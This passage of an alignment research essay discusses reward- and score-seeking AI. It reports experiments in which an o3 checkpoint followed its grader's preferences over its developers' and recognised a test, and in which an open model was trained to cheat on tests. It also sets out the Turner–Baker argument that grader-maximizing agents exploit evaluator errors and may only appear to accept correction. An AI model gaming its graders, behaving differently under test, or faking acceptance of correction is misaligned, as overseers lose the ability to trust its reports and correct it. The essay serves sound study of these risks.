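The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. This is better evidence of score-seeking than a search that picks F by mistake, because the model had learned that the grader and the developers disagreed, and it usually followed the grader's preference. The method also gave the right answer on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

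The promise task has no option like plan T, so it can't show whether the model would alter its grader. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. The second kind would have no reason to please a grader that had lost its influence. Even a model that chooses W may be seeking a high score. In one transcript, a model recognised the test and sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

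Several recent essays argue that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from 2025, points out that rival theories of what powerful AI systems will want all predict behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards. A model could do equally well in training whether it wants reward, has habits that happen to earn reward, or has some unrelated long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It also concedes that the original argument left out how a system might change its motives by reflecting on them.

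Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the reasons to expect reward-seeking models apply equally to models with similar motives. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations. If so, the score-seeking design is too narrow a description even of models that care about their test results. These essays rely mostly on argument, and the o3 experiment covers only a few kinds of task, so neither settles how common such motives are.

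### Three meanings of "operative goal"

An agent's operative goal could be defined as the quantity its planner computes. For MuZero, that quantity is predicted rewards plus the current critic's scores. It only partly determines MuZero's choices, because the policy prior controls which moves the search considers. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz makes a related point in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), where she argues that the values of humans and other animals lie both in how they divide up the possibilities and in the value they assign to each one.

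The operative goal could also be defined as the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour when we assume the agent has it. In an ordinary game of Go, we can predict KataGo's moves well by assuming that it is trying to win, but against an adversary that uses the ring attack, we can predict them better by assuming that it plays the moves its critic rates highly.

This meaning needs some restriction because, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues note, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent does what that policy would do. A useful description of a goal has to be simpler than a list of the agent's actions and has to predict what the agent will do in new situations.

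Finally, the operative goal could be what the agent would protect if its designers tried to correct it. The three meanings often give different answers for the same agent:

| Agent | Quantity it computes | Best predictor of its choices | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-critic, ignores future changes to its critic | Present score of the forecast | The task where the critic is accurate, the score elsewhere | Nothing |
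| Present-critic, plans for such changes | Present score of the forecast | The task where the critic is accurate, the score elsewhere | Its present critic, including the errors |
| Score-seeking | Expected future score | The task until it can tamper, then the score | Whichever critic gives it the highest readings |
| Outcome-seeking | Expected true value | The task, unless its evidence misleads it | Its sources of good evidence |

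MuZero belongs in the first row. If "goal" means the quantity the search computes, its goal is the critic's score. If "goal" means whatever best predicts its moves, its goal is usually to win. If "goal" means something the system would act to protect, MuZero has none, because its search would never act to stop anyone from replacing the critic.

The first meaning is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can yet tell from the weights what quantity, if any, the model is maximizing. Correction is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model to behave better may only change its beliefs about what graders reward. Such a model would appear to accept every correction while still aiming to please the grader.

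## The argument against building agents that maximize evaluations of plans

An agent whose goal is a high rating from its grader will count a plan as a success even if the plan gets that rating by exploiting the grader's errors. In 2022, the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that designers should never give an AI this goal, however good the grader is. Several proposals for safe AI give the AI this goal, for example by having it search for the plans that a wise human judge would rate most highly.

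### The premises

Turner and Baker call the part of an AI that proposes plans the *actor* and the part that rates them the *grader*. The grader may be a learned critic, a person or a formula. In their main example, people want an AI to produce diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The actor's only end is to find plans that the grader rates highly.
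2. Any grader that people can build will overrate some plans, and a few bad plans will get higher ratings than any good one.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a long plan in an open-ended setting leaves room for a great many of these misleading plans.
4. A sufficiently capable actor will find some of them.
5. Therefore, as the actor becomes more capable, it will choose plans that fool the grader over plans that produce diamonds. It is aligned to evaluations of diamonds, and diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting good evaluations.

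Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". People often hope that judging a plan is easier than producing one, but Turner and Baker argue that this stops being true when the actor knows how the grader judges plans and shapes its own to mislead the grader.

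The attacks on KataGo support this premise, since an adversary that loses to human amateurs still caused huge errors in the superhuman program's critic. But the adversary had practised over many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that the risk depends on the actor's abilities, including how much computation it can use to develop an exploit.

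One commenter doubted premise 3, arguing that a grader inside the agent's head is no easier to fool in an open-ended setting than in a narrow one. Turner answered that more can happen in an open-ended setting. Finding a video game position that would manipulate a human judge is probably much harder than finding a real situation that plays on the judge's fears and desires.

Accepting any plan rated above a threshold, instead of the highest-rated plan, doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a plan has 50 actions, with ten options for each. A trick that needs 20 particular actions at the start leaves 30 free, so 10³⁰ plans contain it. Only 10²⁰ plans contain an honest method that needs 30 particular actions. If both get the top rating, an agent that chooses at random among top-rated plans picks the trick ten billion times as often. Turner and Baker worry that the shortest trick might be to launch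 a second AI that persuades the grader. They also doubt that a quantilizer would help, because they don't know which distribution of plans it should start from.

### The two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the conclusion with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She wants him to take his education seriously, and in the example she can choose what he cares about. He could be *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or *evaluation-child*, who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

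Each day, evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate his plans and follows the highest-rated one. Value-child predicts what each plan would lead to and drops any plan in which he doesn't work hard. At first both boys study and behave, because a young child can only think of plans that his mother judges well enough.

As evaluation-child gets smarter, his model of his mother starts to reflect her crush on the gym teacher. It rates plans that keep him near the teacher slightly higher, so he spends more time there and works a little less. Much later, he discovers that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head by 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, which makes this an excellent plan by his own standard. Value-child has no reason to write the symbols, because doing so isn't working hard.

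The blackboard trick is invented, so the story illustrates premise 2 but isn't evidence for it. The story does show that evaluation-child doesn't need to interfere with his mother, only to find a plan that his *present* model of her overrates. The remedy for tampering that Dewey and Demski described, judging futures with the present critic, therefore wouldn't make him work.

### What the argument does not cover

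Turner and Baker's objection is to what a trained agent aims at, so it doesn't rule out using a grader in training. A person who rewards a robot whenever it touches a diamond is grading it, but the robot may learn to pursue diamonds instead of rewards. Grading in training still has risks. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal. The risk is lower when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool for inspecting the main system's internal workings.

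The argument doesn't depend on tampering either, and the grader need not exist. If an AI searched for the plans that Albert Einstein would have rated most highly after thinking about them for a while, it would be searching for plans that would have fooled him.

An agent can use an internal evaluation of plans without making high evaluations its only goal. Suppose someone thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He uses his own evaluation to choose, but his goal is to have fun, and he would be disappointed if the day sounded fun but wasn't. The argument would apply to him if his only goal were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun.

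A reader pointed out that a grader could assign 1 to one exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else, which would leave nothing to exploit. Turner accepted this and limited the claim to cases where people want a good plan that they could not have specified themselves.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems built like brains might acquire goals, distinguished two situations. In the first, the AI's program lists several plans and a grader rates them. In the second, the AI's picture of the world also includes the grader, and the AI favours plans for getting a high rating from it. Byrnes thinks the first is almost trivially true of people, since they do what they feel motivated to do. The second describes a hedonist who aims to feel good about his own thoughts. Turner agreed that the argument about aims concerns only the second.

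Turner and Baker make another argument that does apply to the first situation. An agent that rates every possible plan with a fixed utility function and takes the best one selects for the largest overestimates, even if it doesn't want high ratings. This is the strongest form of the optimizer's curse. This second argument also applies to a program like MuZero, to a degree that depends on how widely it searches.

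### Whether every capable planner searches against its values

Turner recommends agents that consider few plans and choose carefully what to think about next. The alignment writer Wei Dai doubted that this avoids the problem, because people also consider few plans but still fall for scams and invent or join cults. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and so might come across as many dangerous ideas.

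Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else is working to deceive the victim. Dai answered that many crazy ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Dai also worried that an AI that maximizes would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its judgement from the worst ones.

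A small search is safe only if few of the plans an agent thinks of would fool its evaluator. Suppose one in a million would. The agent then has a 0.0003% chance of meeting such a plan if it considers three plans, and a 63% chance if it considers a million. But if the agent has learned to think of plans that get high ratings, and one in ten of them now fools the evaluator, it has a 27% chance of meeting one even if it considers only three. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the most detailed replies to Turner, made the same point without the numbers.

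Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent uses a learned generator to produce five possible changes to its current plan, predicts the consequences of each, and accepts a change if the result is an improvement according to its diamond value. It repeats this until the generator produces nothing better. Shah was surprised, because this looked like the kind of ordinary planner Turner had been criticising. He asked for a definition that would distinguish the two.

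Turner's answer was that the generators would differ. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans because they have spent years caring about different things and learning to predict them. Likewise, an agent that wants diamonds gets better at thinking of ways to make them, and one that wants high ratings gets better at thinking of ways to raise them. The generator plays the same role as MuZero's policy prior. If Turner is right, the two agents could use the same search procedure and evaluator and still differ greatly in how often they exploit the evaluator.

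A separate online discussion considered this question for an agent that plans with a value network and tree search. The agent has learned to recognise diamonds but would also count certain fakes, nicknamed "Liemonds", as real. One participant argued that the planner looks for whatever the value network rates highest, so it will find the fakes. Another replied that training had rewarded ways of making real diamonds and given the agent no reason to look for fakes.

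The first participant then described how a habit of trying odd shortcuts might survive training. When the agent exploits an error in the value network, its trainers mark the result as bad, and training lowers the network's score for it. But training doesn't correct the part of the agent that tries odd shortcuts, and that part is reinforced each time it finds another error. If the agent later moves to an environment with new kinds of fakes, it will still have the habit of looking for them.

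Evidence supports both positions. KataGo's own search rarely reached the ring positions unless an adversary steered it there, which suggests that a search can go years without exploiting large errors. But the robot planners that Tian and colleagues tested had no adversary, and on some tasks they often settled on plans that their world model wrongly predicted would work. Those planners kept adjusting their plans towards a better predicted result, whereas KataGo's search stays close to moves that its policy network already favours.

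Another commenter objected that if planning is effective, people will build planners anyway, so researchers need to learn to make them safe. Turner replied that he opposed certain aims, not planning itself. He conceded that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, because value-child would also be dangerous if his values were bad.

### Whether a value is easier to get right than a grader

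Shah agreed that an agent that aims for high ratings may trick its evaluator. His main objection was that Turner compares a flawed grader with a value the designers have successfully instilled. The mother might instead have produced an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds may similarly reward an AI for producing pictures and end up with one that wants pictures.

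Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. He thinks of a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*. A person who values candy may have thousands of small shards, such as a tendency to reach for candy on seeing it, and would still value candy after losing a few. One student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will probably do well at school. A grader has much less room for error, because an actor searching for highly rated plans needs to find only one that the grader badly overrates.

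Shah agreed that a value can survive the loss of a few pieces, but he worried about a value with the wrong target. An AI that wants pictures of diamonds will pursue them as competently as another AI would pursue diamonds.

Even a mistake that looks harmless can do this. Suppose people rate the squares of the corridor by how much each one helps the agent, giving A 0.81, B 0.9 and C 1, and the designers then use these ratings as rewards. The ratings are correct as values, but an agent that stands still on C now receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. Entering the goal gives a reward of only 1 and ends the task, so the agent will never do it.

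Charles Foster, who mostly sided with Turner, compared the two designs by what their designers must get right. To build an agent that pursues ratings, they must get it to care about the grader's output and also build a grader that it can't exploit. To build an agent that values diamonds directly, they only have to get it to care about diamonds. That agent may still make mistakes about how to produce diamonds, but it will try to correct those mistakes.

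Shah gave two replies. The first was that two small errors can do less harm than one large one, so an approach with more tasks isn't necessarily worse. The second was that the tasks are connected. To instil the right value, trainers have to judge the agent's behaviour correctly, or they will reward the wrong things, as with the pictures. If they can judge it that well, they already have a grader that is hard to fool. Shah called this second argument loose, because judging plans fairly well might be enough to instil a value, while a grader facing a capable actor might have to be almost perfect.

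The experiments with process reward models (PRMs) give Shah some support. Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM only as a training signal, which Turner and Baker exempt from their argument, but the language model still learned to exploit it. A grader's flaws can therefore shape a policy that has no aim concerning the grader. However, the reward came from the PRM alone, and trainers who also checked the answers would have noticed the problem quickly.

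Shah also thought that a grader only needs to be good enough that the particular agent can't exploit its errors. He noted that Turner had pictured a grader that is given only the finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader that was also given the reasoning behind the plan would be more likely to identify what the sequence was for. This helps only if that reasoning actually produced the plan.

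Foster concluded that designers most need a way to read an AI's reasons from its internal computations, which would make either design safer. He still found direct values more promising on balance, though not obviously so. Shah considered reading an AI's reasons one way to evaluate its plans accurately. He also expected most AI systems built in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if their developers trained them with human judgements of their plans. The disagreement is therefore more about which problem to work on than about what to build.

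### Whether reflection keeps an agent from fooling itself

Turner expects value-child to do better because value-child can think about his own thinking. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that searching for the most convincing diamond plan would lead it to a plan that deceives it and produces few diamonds, so it has a reason not to search that way. Foster described the exhaustive planner as an agent that considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but never what would happen if it chose its plans by this method.

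Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested how an agent could coherently distrust its own evaluator. If the evaluator is meant to approximate some ideal standard, the agent can use it to give a low rating to the plan "search widely and do whatever I rate highest", because the winner would probably be a plan the evaluator had overrated. Dai objected that he doesn't know his own ideal standard, so it is unclear what his evaluator would be approximating. Turner thinks people have no such standard, only their many learned influences.

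Byrnes makes a related argument in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. He thinks an AI that values human flourishing would not change itself so that it falsely believed people were flourishing. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loves the moon would not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and make himself believe it was the moon, because he would judge this plan by what he values now.

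A reader of Byrnes replied that people do this all the time. Someone who knows the moon only as a white shape overhead may be satisfied with the paper. Some bodybuilders use synthol to look more muscular, and people who value harmony often avoid conflicts in ways that make them harder to resolve. People's present values can also keep them from correcting the mistake. A person who counts the paper as the moon will see little point in protecting a distant rock, because the paper is much easier to keep safe.

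Whether reflection helps therefore depends on what the agent uses to check itself. In the earlier example, where the critic overrates options with a rare flaw, picking the best-scoring of 100 options gave much worse results than picking the best-scoring of ten. An agent that compared these two searches by their past results would stop at ten options, but one that compared them by the scores of the winning options would choose 100, because the flawed options score so highly.

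Shah doubted that reflection favours either design. An agent that values diamonds might think of a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. If it runs so many factories that a 0.001% saving matters, it has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Shah thought one could describe this planning as a search for errors in the agent's own concept of a diamond. An agent that wants high ratings could also be cautious, if its grader rejected plans that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader.

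Byrnes objected to Turner's claim that value-child has no conflict with himself. If a programmer wants diamonds and the AI has a slightly different idea of what a diamond is, the AI will find plans that it considers clever but the programmer considers exploits. There is still a conflict, but it is between the AI and the programmer instead of within the AI. Turner later attributed much of his apparent disagreement with Byrnes to unclear writing in the original essay.

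### The premises in existing systems

Neither MuZero nor search guided by a PRM meets all four premises fully:

| Premise | MuZero | Language-model search with a PRM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's end is a high rating | No | Not for the search program, possibly for the language model |
| The grader overrates some bad plans | Very likely, judging by KataGo | Yes |
| There are a great many possible plans | Yes, within the limits of a game | Yes |
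| The search finds the overrated plans | Sometimes, but the policy prior limits it | Sometimes, but the language model's usual output limits it |

MuZero selects by score but does not represent its critic as something to please, so only the argument about wide search applies to it. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, much larger searches guided by the policy prior lowered MuZero's scores only slightly, but its performance collapsed when the search did not use the prior. MuZero is therefore poorly described as an exhaustive search, and the damage that Turner and Baker predict appears mainly when designers make the search more exhaustive.

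The language model limits search over text in a similar way, because when it is just solving the problem, it seldom writes the text that a reward model overrates most. Tiwari and colleagues did find overrated strings, but Gui and colleagues, who used other reward models, rarely saw accuracy fall as they compared more answers.

This protection weakens if the language model has learned what its grader rewards. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested usually did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when it believed OpenAI's leadership preferred something else. Of the systems described here, it comes closest to satisfying premise 1, although the test doesn't show that a high rating was its only goal. If developers used such a model to propose steps and ranked them with a grader whose preferences it had learned, it might already be writing its proposals to score well with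 that grader, in which case comparing only a few of them would offer much less protection.
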